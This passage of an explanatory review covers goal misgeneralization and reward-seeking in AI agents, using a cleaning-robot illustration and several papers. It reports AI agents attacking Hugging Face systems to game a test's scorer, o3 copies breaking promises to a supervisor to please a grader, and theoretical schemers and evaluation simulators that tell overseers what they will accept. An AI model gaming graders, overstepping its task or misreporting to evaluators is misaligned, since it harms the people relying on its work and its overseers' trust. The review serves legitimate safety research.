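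The same uncertainty affects a more serious incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded in August that the agents instead seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, so they could get it to accept their cheating. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that this was the most common motive for joining the attack in the agents' written reasoning. The agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

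Many of the agents involved had a task that was impossible because of a fault in the test, so their behavior could distinguish between two goals. An agent trying to do the task as intended could have reported that it was impossible, while an agent trying to get a passing score had to find another way to pass. The agents were also wrong about what caused a pass. They thought the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had not switched on any such check. If the agents had known this, they could have cheated successfully much earlier. Knowing more about the scorer would have made them better at getting a passing score without giving them any reason to do the task as intended.

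However, the evidence about motives comes largely from what the agents wrote while reasoning, and the investigators had to use AI agents that were often unreliable to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. An agent might chase scores because training sometimes rewarded it for tricking a scorer, or because it learned to value scores from tasks that were all graded accurately, and the August findings fit both explanations.

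A more direct way to study an agent's goal is to change its beliefs about the source of reward and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A high score doesn't prove this, because a model can earn a lot of reward without representing the grader.

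The experiment has three steps:

1. Make two copies of the same model.
2. Train one copy further on invented documents according to which the grader rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Train the other copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
3. Give both copies a coding task that they can complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor, and compare how often they break it.

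Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the statement or recognize it as a test. Since the copies differ only in the documents, comparing them amounts to intervening on the model's beliefs.

Copies of a late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time if they had learned that it rewarded honesty. Copies of an earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed, so the late version was usually honest against the apparent wishes of its developer. It tended to do what the grader rewarded, even when the documents swapped the two preferences.

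The pattern extended to harmless matters such as coding style. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the tendency to side with one of them changed comparatively little.

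These results partly resolve the doubt about inner goals by showing that a belief about the grader helps to produce the behaviour. A simple habit of completing tasks would not be so sensitive to what the documents said about grading. But the method doesn't show whether the model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues regard reward-seeking as something a model may do in some settings and not in others. The documents may also have had side effects. In the earlier version of o3, both sets made broken promises less common, perhaps just by drawing attention to honesty.

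Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Reward misspecification is the obvious explanation here, since the training deliberately rewarded cheating.

With o3 it is harder to tell. If the graders in its training were always right, pursuing their approval would have earned the same rewards as pursuing the intended goal, and o3's growing attention to graders would reflect a proxy that training failed to rule out. If the graders sometimes made mistakes, training would have directly favoured pursuing their approval over the intended goal.

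## How can a proxy and the intended goal both cause reward?

A proxy and the intended goal can both cause reward if one produces the other, as keys led to opened chests. They can also be separate causes of reward that always occur together in training. Either way, an agent can pursue the proxy while knowing exactly what causes its reward. No experiment described so far established that an agent had this knowledge, but we can stipulate it in an invented example.

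### A cleaning robot

The following robot is an illustration, not an experiment. It starts in a room with a dirty floor. If it scrubs (S = 1), the floor becomes clean (G = 1). A camera then registers a clean floor (M = 1), and the robot gets a reward of 1, less the cost of its effort. Scrubbing also makes a noise (N = 1). The designers want a clean floor, so G is the intended goal. Leaving out the cost of effort, the arrows are

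- scrubbing → clean floor → camera reading → reward
- scrubbing → noise

Scrubbing carries a penalty of 0.3. Some rooms contain a rug, which the robot can pull over the dirt so that the camera registers a clean floor. Others contain a radio, which makes the same noise as scrubbing. Pulling the rug or switching on the radio carries a penalty of 0.1. But in training the floor always starts dirty and there is no rug or radio, so the robot can only scrub or do nothing.

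So S, G, M and N are either all 1 or all 0 in training. We can't tell from any record of training which of them produce the reward, but we can find out by intervening. Suppose the floor is dirty and the robot is idle, so the reward is 0.

- do(S = 1): someone makes the robot scrub. The floor becomes clean, the camera registers it, and the reward is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.
- do(G = 1): someone else cleans the floor. The reward is 1, because the robot has made no effort.
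- do(M = 1): someone feeds the camera a picture of a clean floor. The reward is 1 and the floor stays dirty.
- do(N = 1): someone plays a recording of scrubbing. The reward stays at 0.

Scrubbing, a clean floor and the camera reading therefore all cause reward. Noise does not cause reward, and is correlated with it only because scrubbing causes both.

Suppose four robots all have this correct causal model, including the facts about rugs and radios. Each robot values one of the four variables at 1 and subtracts the same penalty for effort as the reward function. The noise robot, for example, maximizes N minus effort. In a training room, scrubbing is worth 0.7 to every robot and doing nothing is worth 0, so all four scrub and earn a reward of 0.7.

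The four objectives also give equal scores when the robot behaves badly. A robot that scrubs with probability p has an expected reward of 0.7p and the same expected score on each objective. However long training lasts, the rewards can never be evidence for one objective over another.

The robots behave differently in other rooms. The numbers in the table are the rewards that the original formula would give them.

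| Robot pursues | Dirty floor, with a rug | Floor already clean | Dirty floor, with a radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing (S) | scrubs, 0.7 | scrubs, 0.7 | scrubs, 0.7 |
| Clean floor (G) | scrubs, 0.7 | does nothing, 1 | scrubs, 0.7 |
| Camera reading (M) | covers the dirt, 0.9 | does nothing, 1 | scrubs, 0.7 |
| Noise (N) | scrubs, 0.7 | scrubs, 0.7 | switches on the radio, −0.1 |

The robots agree on the facts. The noise robot correctly predicts that switching on the radio will leave the floor dirty and reduce its reward by 0.1. It switches on the radio anyway because that is the easiest way to make a noise.

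The robots earn exactly the same reward in training only because the training rooms are so bare. If scrubbing harder made more noise, a robot that valued extra noise might tire itself out and earn less than the others. If one training room in a hundred started clean, the robots that pursue scrubbing or noise would earn 0.003 less on average than the other two. Real training will usually include some differences like these, but they may be too small to matter much, as with the few mazes that had the cheese elsewhere.

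### Is the rug a failure of the goal or of the reward?

In the room with the rug, the reward formula itself ranks covering the dirt highest. The robot's score of 0.9 points to reward misspecification under the test that Langosco and colleagues suggest. Yet the formula ranked every action correctly in the training rooms. Langosco and colleagues accept that a misspecified reward can work well in training and fail only in new situations, where the result can look much like goal misgeneralization.

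Other papers draw the boundary differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, as a kind of goal misgeneralization. It adds that a faulty specification and a misgeneralized goal can occur together. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method assumes that the reward still favours the true goal in situations that distinguish it from a proxy, but they warn that real reward functions may be wrong in these corner cases.

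If a person inspected the floor instead of a camera, covering the dirt would earn −0.1, and the case would be plain goal misgeneralization. The robot's training would have been the same, since the person and the camera would have agreed about every training room. The label depends on how someone would have scored a situation that never came up. (It matters in practice if the designers add rooms with rugs to the training, because with the camera they would be rewarding the wrong robot.)

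This problem doesn't arise in the other two rooms. The formula gives a robot 0.3 less reward for scrubbing a clean floor than for leaving it alone, and it penalizes switching on the radio.

### Upstream causes

The scrubbing robot pursues an upstream cause, a variable that produces the intended outcome and, through it, the reward. This kind of proxy fails when the outcome has already come about some other way, as when the floor is already clean. It also fails when the proxy no longer produces the outcome, for example if the robot's water is so dirty that scrubbing leaves the floor no cleaner.

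Langosco and colleagues sort their examples into four kinds of proxy. They call moving right in CoinRun a directional proxy, heading for the corner of the maze a location proxy, and collecting keys an instrumental goal. In causal terms, all of these were upstream causes of reward in training. (Their fourth kind, an ambiguous observation, covers the yellow line.)

Such proxies are real causes of reward, though writers often describe goal misgeneralization as the result of spurious correlations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) does so in its list of reasons why an unwanted goal might be consistently correlated with reward. Its example is acquiring resources, which training might consistently reinforce as a goal because many real tasks require it. But if a task requires resources, acquiring them helps cause success. The correlation is spurious only in the sense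 that it may not hold everywhere, and an agent that understood the task perfectly would still have good reason to acquire resources during training.

### Mediators

The camera reading is a mediator between the clean floor and the reward. A clean floor earns nothing unless the camera registers it, while a clean camera reading earns the reward whatever the state of the floor. This makes a mediator a more dependable source of reward than the intended outcome itself. An upstream cause can stop producing reward in a new room, but the camera reading produces it as long as the reward formula stays the same. (Only an intervention that set the floor and the reading to different values would show how little the floor matters once the reading is fixed.)

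Some goals concern the physical process that delivers the reward, such as a human supervisor recording a number. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* calls these goals feedback-mechanism-related and argues that an agent could become fixated on this process even if the designers specified the reward perfectly, because interfering directly with the process can earn a high reward under any reward function.

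Economists and policy researchers know a similar problem as Goodhart's law, according to which a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone uses it to control things. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, include the case of a regulator who intervenes on a variable X in the chain

goal → X → metric.

Once the regulator sets X, the goal and the metric are independent, so the metric can rise while the goal stays where it was. This can happen even if the regulator has no uncertainty and understands the causal relationships, because its own action breaks the link between the two. Likewise, the robot's causal model correctly represents the camera reading as an effect of the clean floor, and the rug as a way to get that reading without a clean floor.

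In Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, the regulator cares about the goal and uses the metric as a stand-in, so it fails by its own standards when the two diverge. The camera robot, by contrast, has succeeded by its own standards, and the dirty floor is a failure only by its designers' standards.

### Several causes added together

Reward may also depend on two or more things at once. Suppose the designers want the room to smell fresh as well as to have a clean floor. They write

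reward = ½G + ½F − effort,

where F is 1 if the room smells fresh. In training, the robot scrubs with scented soap, which achieves both, so scrubbing still earns 0.7. A robot that values only the fresh smell, at 1, will scrub in every training room.

If the robot is then given an air freshener that subtracts 0.1 from its reward when used, it sprays the room and leaves the floor dirty. It earns 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, although scrubbing would have earned 0.7.

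Here the fresh smell directly causes reward both in training and in the new room. The reward function is correct in both places, so it would penalize the robot for its choice. The robot's causal model is also correct. The robot has learned to pursue one part of what the designers wanted because in training it could never get that part without the rest.

Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a related mistake, in which a goal has several causes and the metric is related to only some of them. They model it as

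goal = metric + X + random error,

where X is the cause that the metric misses. As long as X varies in the way the regulator assumes errors vary, leaving it out just makes the metric less precise. If X behaves differently from that, the metric can mislead systematically. With the scented soap nothing looks imprecise at all, because the smell and the clean floor coincide in every training room, and the gap appears only when the robot finds the air freshener.

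### Two properties of one object

Sometimes the proxy and the intended goal are properties of the same object, so they can't be drawn on a graph as separate events with an arrow between them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) imagines an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. As with the yellow line, the rewards fit both properties equally well, being a door and being red.

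Suppose someone moves the agent to a door during training. The agent gets the reward, but it is now both at a door and at something red, so no intervention on its position can show which of the two matters for the reward. Finding out would require repainting a door or adding a red object that isn't a door, and neither happens in training.

Whether a variable counts as a cause depends partly on how finely the graph divides things up. A graph with a single node for "at a red door" would correctly predict the result of moving the agent anywhere in any training maze, but it could not represent the difference between the goal of reaching red things and the goal of reaching doors. A richer model, with separate nodes for the shape and colour of objects, could represent that difference and predict the effect of painting a door blue. But it would still be equally useful to an agent with either goal.

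### Pursuing something that does not cause reward

The noise robot shows that a proxy doesn't need to cause reward. The robot's world model correctly represents noise as having no effect on reward, yet the robot earns as much reward in training as one that pursues a clean floor. This requires only that the easiest way to make a noise in training also cleans the floor.

This differs from a mistake about causes, which Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated with a simulated dog that has to decide whether to wear a coat for its walk. The dog gets the most reward for going out without a coat in the sun and loses points if it dresses wrongly for the weather. A barometer in the house helps predict the weather. The dog can press a button that sets the barometer to high, but this doesn't change the air pressure or the weather.

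Ashton trained two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each with the true air pressure hidden from the dog. DQN learns from stored past experience. In all ten runs, it learned to press the button whenever the reading was low and then go out without a coat. A2C learns only from the behaviour it is currently following, and in every run it learned to wait for a high reading, which was the best strategy. The DQN dogs earned 2.05 points on average, while the A2C dogs earned 4.15. When the dog could observe the pressure directly, DQN also found the best strategy every time.

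Ashton suspects that DQN failed because its memory did not include the dog's previous action, so it mixed up real high readings with readings that the dog had produced itself. Whatever the reason, the dog was confused about what it could influence. This confusion lowered its reward during training, and better information removed the confusion. The noise robot has no mistaken belief to correct and loses no reward during training.

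A variable that correlates with what the designers want, without causing it, can also cause the reward. Language models often learn from a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. The reward model may then learn to treat length as a sign of quality, in which case training will favour longer answers that are no better. Intervening on an answer's length would change its reward without changing its quality.

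In that example, the reward model has made a causal mistake, but the language model may not have. If the language model pads its answers because it has correctly learned that padding raises its score, its causal knowledge is helping it pursue the wrong goal.

### The categories of 2019

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues used causal graphs to classify the ways a proxy can produce good behaviour in training. They compare the base objective, which training selects for, with the mesa-objective, which the trained network itself searches for ways to achieve. They describe two special cases, both involving cleaning robots.

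In side-effect alignment, pursuing the mesa-objective increases the base objective. For example, a robot that maximizes the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor will keep floors clean in training. But if it later gets the chance to scatter the dust back on the floor and sweep it up again, it will.

In instrumental alignment, causation runs the other way, so increasing the base objective increases the mesa-objective. A robot that maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor as long as that is the easiest way to get dust, but it may discover that it can vacuum up the soil from a potted plant instead.

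In the general case, some variable X is an ancestor of both objectives in the graph, and both increase when X does. In the earlier example, if a clean floor is the base objective, the scrubbing robot is side-effect aligned and the camera robot is instrumentally aligned. The noise robot is an instance of the general case, because scrubbing produces both the noise and the clean floor.

The word "instrumental" can be confusing here. Langosco and colleagues call keys an instrumental goal because they are used to open chests. In the 2019 scheme, an agent that collects keys for their own sake is side-effect aligned, because it opens chests as a side effect of pursuing keys.

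These categories describe how the proxy relates to the base objective, so a proxy's category doesn't determine whether it causes reward. The camera reading and the dust in the vacuum cleaner are both examples of instrumental alignment. Changing the camera reading changes the reward, but putting dust into the vacuum cleaner doesn't necessarily change it.

Strictly speaking, the base objective is the criterion that training uses, which for the first cleaning robot is the camera reading minus effort. The camera robot then has exactly the right objective, and the robot that pursues a clean floor is merely side-effect aligned with it. Hubinger and colleagues can accept this because they treat the gap between the training criterion and the designers' intentions as a separate problem, which they call outer alignment. But an agent whose objective matches the training criterion perfectly can serve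 the designers worse than one with the right kind of proxy.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe a robot that is safer because of its ignorance. Its objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence, and it cleans well because it wrongly believes that cleaning completely destroys dirt. If its model of the world improves, it will stop cleaning. They call this suboptimality alignment. It is the reverse of Ashton's dog, which behaved badly only because it was confused.

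In a final example, a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else can turn it on. The reward depends only on whether the lamp is lit. An agent that maximizes button presses will behave exactly like one that maximizes light. Yet the training data contain evidence that the reward depends on the light, because it arrives when the lamp comes on, ten seconds after the press. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that training may fail to produce an agent that pursues the base objective even when the data are sufficient to identify it, because training selects agents only for their behavior.

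### Goals on the far side of reward

Reward has effects as well as causes, because training uses it to select which behaviour survives. Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, published in December 2025, includes these effects. It describes cognitive patterns, which are parts of an AI's computation that help choose its actions. The nodes of the model's causal graph are possible consequences of those actions, including a pattern's own influence on the AI's behaviour in deployment. The model predicts that the patterns most likely to survive are those whose actions in training do most to increase that influence.

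If we extend the graph for the cleaning robot in the same way, it becomes

scrubbing → clean floor → camera reading → reward → training keeps the behaviour → the robot cleans offices for years.

A robot could pursue any of these things and still scrub in training. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a later post in which one of the model's authors summarizes and extends it, there are three main families of motivation that lead to the fittest possible behaviour:

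- Fitness-seekers pursue influence in deployment, or something just upstream of it, such as reward.
- Schemers pursue a consequence of having that influence, such as long-term power, and seek influence as a means to it.
- Kludges are collections of motivations from further upstream that together produce the fittest behaviour.

Achieving a schemer's goal is an effect of reward, not a cause of it. Guaranteeing the robot years of work in offices would not raise its reward in training. The robot would scrub because it knew that earning reward was the way to get that work. In the 2019 terms, this is close to instrumental alignment, where reward helps bring about what the agent wants.

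All three families behave approximately the same way in training, so the model can't distinguish between them by behaviour alone. Which one training produces depends on what Redwood Research calls implicit priors, such as a preference for simple motivations. But the families may generalize very differently. The post suggests that kludges are probably less dangerous than the other two, because they are less ambitious and less coherent in unfamiliar circumstances. An AI that has only learned to hard-code the expected answers to faulty tests has little reason to do anything unprecedented, whereas one that pursues reward itself has a reason to look for new ways of getting it.

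Redwood Research also argues that reward deserves less special attention than it usually gets, since several nearby goals fit training just as well. An AI might pursue the reward for the whole episode, or it might care only about the return on its current action, which is

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ discounts later rewards. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. In that case the two goals lead to the same behaviour, but they can come apart when rewards arrive at several points along the way.

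An AI might instead pursue influence in deployment directly. One way to distinguish it from an AI that pursues reward is what the post calls an honest test, in which the developers truthfully offer the AI full control over its own training inside an isolated system. An AI that cares only about its current reward should set the reward to its maximum, even if the developers will then refuse to deploy it, while an AI that cares about being deployed should leave the reward alone. However, an AI may not believe the offer, and Redwood Research worries that training against the results would either teach it to distrust such offers or replace a visible reward-seeker with something harder to detect.

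A major objection to the behavioral selection model is that it leaves out reflection. The model describes which motivations training would select, but an AI that thinks about its own goals, or shares memories with other copies of itself, might end up with different ones. The objection is worth taking seriously because much of what people care about comes from deliberation and culture, and evolution did not select for it directly.

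Redwood Research expects that fitness-seeking goals would often not survive reflection. An AI that cares mostly about its current reward may also care slightly about something long-term, and only the long-term goal gives it much reason to influence what it will want in the future. The idea of reward is also hard to apply far from training. For example, it is unclear what an AI that pursues reward would do if it completely controlled how reward is assigned. Both arguments are speculative, and Redwood Research accepts that the results of reflection are hard to predict.

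## Why does knowing the causes of reward not fix the goal?

Knowing the causes of reward does not determine an agent's goal, because training rewards what the agent does regardless of why. This problem is easy to confuse with a lack of evidence, where nobody can tell from the training record which variable the reward depends on.

If a cleaning robot cannot tell whether it earns its reward for the clean floor or for the camera reading, showing it the reward formula could remove this uncertainty. But the robot that pursues noise already knows the formula, and learning more about the reward would give it no reason to change its goal.

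### What the evidence leaves open

Most of the theory about missing evidence comes from reward learning, in which an algorithm tries to recover a reward function from data such as an expert's behaviour or a person's choices between two examples. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which reward functions remain possible even with unlimited data of a given kind. They treat a data source as a function f that turns the true reward function into data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can distinguish R₁ from R₂.

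This is harmless if both reward functions lead to the same result in the intended use. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless in every environment because it never changes how policies rank.

A person who always picks the better of two examples reveals nothing about this scale. Oddly, a person who makes mistakes can reveal more. Skalse and colleagues consider someone who prefers example 2 to example 1 with probability

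exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns and β measures the person's reliability. Such a person makes more mistakes when the returns are close, so the error rate shows how far apart they are. If β is 1, picking the better example 73% of the time means that the returns differ by about 1, and picking it 88% of the time means that they differ by about 2. Real people's mistakes are unlikely to follow this formula exactly.

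Another ambiguity, potential shaping, is harmless only while the agent discounts later rewards by the same factor γ. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This moves reward earlier or later without changing which policies are best. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), economists proved in 2002 that, under a standard model of choice, an expert's behaviour leaves essentially only this ambiguity if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

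Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how ambiguity about the reward can become harmful. Suppose an agent can go directly to its destination or stop at another state on the way. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtracting 10 from the reward for the next step leaves the detour's value unchanged, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. With γ = 0.5, the same changes raise the detour's value by 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4, which may be enough to make it the better route.

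### When the dynamics change

A further ambiguity arises if the reward can depend on where an action happens to take the agent. Two reward functions can then assign different rewards to the action's possible results but have the same average. That average depends on how likely each result is, so the two functions may have different averages in another environment.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to go right moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The other directions work the same way. The following rewards fit their example, with numbers chosen for illustration.

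| Where the agent lands | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns an average of (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 under R₁ and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under R₂. Under both, trying to go left earns −1 and trying to go up or down earns 0. Both reward functions therefore favour going right, and someone who watched the agent forever could not tell which one it was following.

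If the grid stops being slippery, the agent always lands where it intends. Going right still earns 1 under R₁, but under R₂ it earns −1 and going left earns 1, so the two reward functions have opposite optimal policies.

Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general result. Wherever the dynamics change, even slightly, there is a reward function that has the same average rewards as the true one before the change and any average rewards we like afterwards. To see why, suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability and earns 1 on average. Later, the probability of A rises to 0.6. Can we find rewards x for A and y for B that fit the old average but make the new one −10? We need

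- 0.5x + 0.5y = 1
- 0.6x + 0.4y = −10

The solution is x = −54 and y = 56. A solution always exists because two different sets of probabilities give two independent equations.

However, these rewards are strange, and they get stranger as the change gets smaller. If the probability of A rises only to 0.51, we need x = −549 and y = 551. Few designers would write such a reward function, and a learner that prefers simple reward functions would be unlikely to infer it.

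Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis concerns the worst case. They note that this ambiguity disappears if we consider only rewards that depend on the state and action, but this helps only if the true reward has that form. They also suggest that a learner that prefers simple rewards could do well if the true reward is probably simple and the simple candidates are not themselves too ambiguous.

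An agent in reinforcement learning has better evidence than someone who only watches its behaviour, because it receives the rewards. If R₂ were the true reward function, the agent would lose a point each time it landed straight to the right, and could work out that landing there was bad. But its training algorithm may not retain this information. Many algorithms learn a Q-function, which gives the expected return of each action in each state. Skalse and colleagues prove that R₁ and R₂ give the same Q-function on the slippery grid. An agent that kept only its Q-function would therefore keep going right once the grid was no longer slippery and lose a point at every step, even though it had lost points for landing there during training.

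Some uncertainty remains even for a learner that sees the exact total reward of every possible training episode. Those totals put no constraint on rewards for events that cannot happen in training, such as covering dirt with a rug in a room that has no rug. If deployment mostly involves such events, Skalse and colleagues note, the learned reward function will depend mainly on the learner's inductive bias. (Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity, as both they and *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) point out.)

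Designers who watch a trained agent also have to infer its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an agent's behaviour determines its world model, and what the agent might do in a changed environment given the remaining uncertainty. Even designers who know the agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do there.

### Planning better towards the wrong goal

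Suppose we improve the agent's knowledge of its environment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with two learned models:

- a transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which predicts the next state from the current state and action
- a reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), which predicts the reward in each state

PlaNet, an agent from 2018, roughly works by using a transition model to predict where several sequences of actions would lead, adding up the predicted rewards for each and following the best plan. A better transition model would probably make such an agent fail less often through incompetence. But if its reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

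Suppose a person inspects the cleaning robot's floor, so covering the dirt with a rug would really earn a reward of −0.1. But the robot's reward model has learned to predict a reward of 1 for a floor that looks clean, minus a penalty for effort. If the robot's transition model gives the rug only a 50% chance of hiding the dirt, the robot's expected reward is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for using the rug and 0.7 for scrubbing, so it scrubs. If we then correct the transition model to predict that the rug will always hide the dirt, the expected reward for using the rug rises to 0.9, and the robot uses the rug instead of scrubbing.

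The robot's reward model is wrong, which could be called a false belief, and correcting it would get the robot to scrub again. In a planner like this one, the reward model both predicts the reward and determines what the agent pursues, so correcting the prediction also changes the goal. But a trained network may predict reward accurately in one part and choose its actions by some other standard, as the noise robot does.

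### A theorem about agents with correct models

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training can be compatible with the wrong goal even if the agent has no false beliefs. They study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe, a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021.

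Their first example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers have the same reports, so they can reward correct answers about these measurements. But nobody measures sunshine. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI may be able to infer whether it was sunny, but the developers can't check its answer directly. The causal graph has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

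An agent is robustly capable if it has an optimal policy for every change in the environment. Suppose the agent knows that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. If its reward depends on the actual weather, a robustly capable agent will stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements or from how windy it usually is. An agent can also be robustly capable with respect to a particular utility function on a limited set of situations, such as those in training.

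Richens and Everitt are among the paper's co-authors. The paper notes that their 2024 theorems, which derive a causal model from an agent's robustness, assume the agent's utility function is fixed, whereas a trained agent may acquire a goal that matches the training objective only in training. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* partly relaxes this assumption, but Friedl and colleagues point out that it considers only proxies that stay correlated with the true utility after the environment changes.

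The proof needs three definitions, where U is the training objective and Ũ is some other utility function:

- Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, in every training distribution, exactly the same policies are optimal for both.
- Ũ diverges substantially from U if there is some distribution in which every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U.
- An agent's goal misgeneralizes if the agent is optimal for U in every training distribution but, in new distributions, is optimal for some Ũ and does very badly on U.

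This last definition requires more competence than the 2022 definitions. The agent must pursue the wrong goal optimally, so one that pursues it imperfectly would not strictly count.

Friedl and colleagues then prove a lemma. Suppose a training method may produce any agent that is optimal for U in training. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the method may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralizes. The proof has five steps:

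1. Consider an agent that is optimal for Ũ in every possible distribution and has a correct causal model of the environment. Such an agent exists mathematically, because in each distribution some policy is best for Ũ.
2. In the training distributions, this agent is optimal for Ũ. Since training is ambiguous, it is optimal for U there too.
3. It is therefore one of the agents that the method may produce.
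4. Because Ũ diverges substantially from U, there is a distribution in which every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U. This can't be a training distribution, because there the same policies are optimal for both.
5. In that new distribution, the agent pursues Ũ perfectly and does very badly on U, so its goal has misgeneralized.

The noise robot is an agent of this kind, and the room with a radio is the new distribution. (Whether a reward of −0.1 instead of 0.7 counts as "very bad" is up to us, since the definition sets no threshold.)

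The agent's causal model is correct throughout the proof. This avoids a limitation of the 2024 theorems, which guarantee only that an agent understands the causes of the utility it actually pursues. Friedl and colleagues can choose an agent that already has the knowledge, so they do not have to derive it from the agent's behaviour. However, the proof therefore shows only that such an agent is possible.

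### Honest answers and answers that pass

The main theorem applies the lemma to honesty. Suppose an AI learns to say whether pieces of computer code are correct, and a human engineer checks its answers. The training code is simple enough that the engineer is always right. Two goals then fit the training equally well:

- give the answer that is most likely to be true
- give the answer that the engineer will believe to be true

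Later, the AI sees code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. An honest agent reports them, but an agent with the second goal, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, says the code is correct.

To prove the theorem, let U give 1 for the most probable answer given the agent's information, and let Ũ give 1 for the answer that matches the evaluator's. While the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same policies are optimal for both. If the evaluator makes mistakes in some distribution outside training, U and Ũ reward different answers there. The lemma then implies that a training strategy which is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluator, even if all the feedback in training was correct.

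With a correct model, the simulator can predict both that the code will fail and that the engineer will approve it. Friedl and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently capable agent's best guess will be right if its observations are enough to determine the answer. Better knowledge therefore makes an honest agent more accurate, but it also helps a simulator predict what the evaluator will accept.

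The last step of the proof requires the evaluator's mistakes to be common in at least one new distribution. If the engineer misses a fault in only one program in a thousand, the simulator will do almost as well as the honest agent, and the two goals will not diverge substantially. But if half of the new programs contain faults that the engineer misses, the simulator will be wrong half the time. Someone could usually create such a distribution by collecting programs that the engineer gets wrong.

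Reward is misspecified if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. The policy that earns the most reward then copies those mistakes, so every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

### How likely is the wrong goal?

The theorem shows that a wrong goal may result, but not how often. It covers only training strategies that are indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, the algorithm may produce any of them. The proof relies heavily on this assumption, because it then only has to show that at least one of these agents has the wrong goal.

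In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues claim more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. Taken literally, this goes beyond the theorem, because an algorithm could judge agents only by their behaviour and still have an inductive bias that always leads to the honest one. But developers who don't understand that bias have no grounds for relying on it, so the theorem still limits what they can guarantee.

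Calculating a probability requires an assumption about which goals training is likely to produce. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses one that Krakovna and Kramar used in 2023, roughly that an agent is equally likely to learn each reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in training. They construct a situation outside training in which most of these reward functions would not favour letting someone shut the agent down.

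I doubt that equal probabilities are a good guide to real training. With the four cleaning robots, equal probabilities would give the intended goal a one in four chance. If we then noticed that a shiny floor was another possible goal, that chance would fall to one in five, although nothing about the training had changed.

The theorem also does not rule out methods that look inside the agent. If developers could read the agent's beliefs from its internal workings, they could reject a simulator that behaved perfectly in training. Friedl and colleagues mention, as a subject for future research, feedback from interpretability methods, which try to work out what a network represents. They also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which may not be true for a very advanced system.

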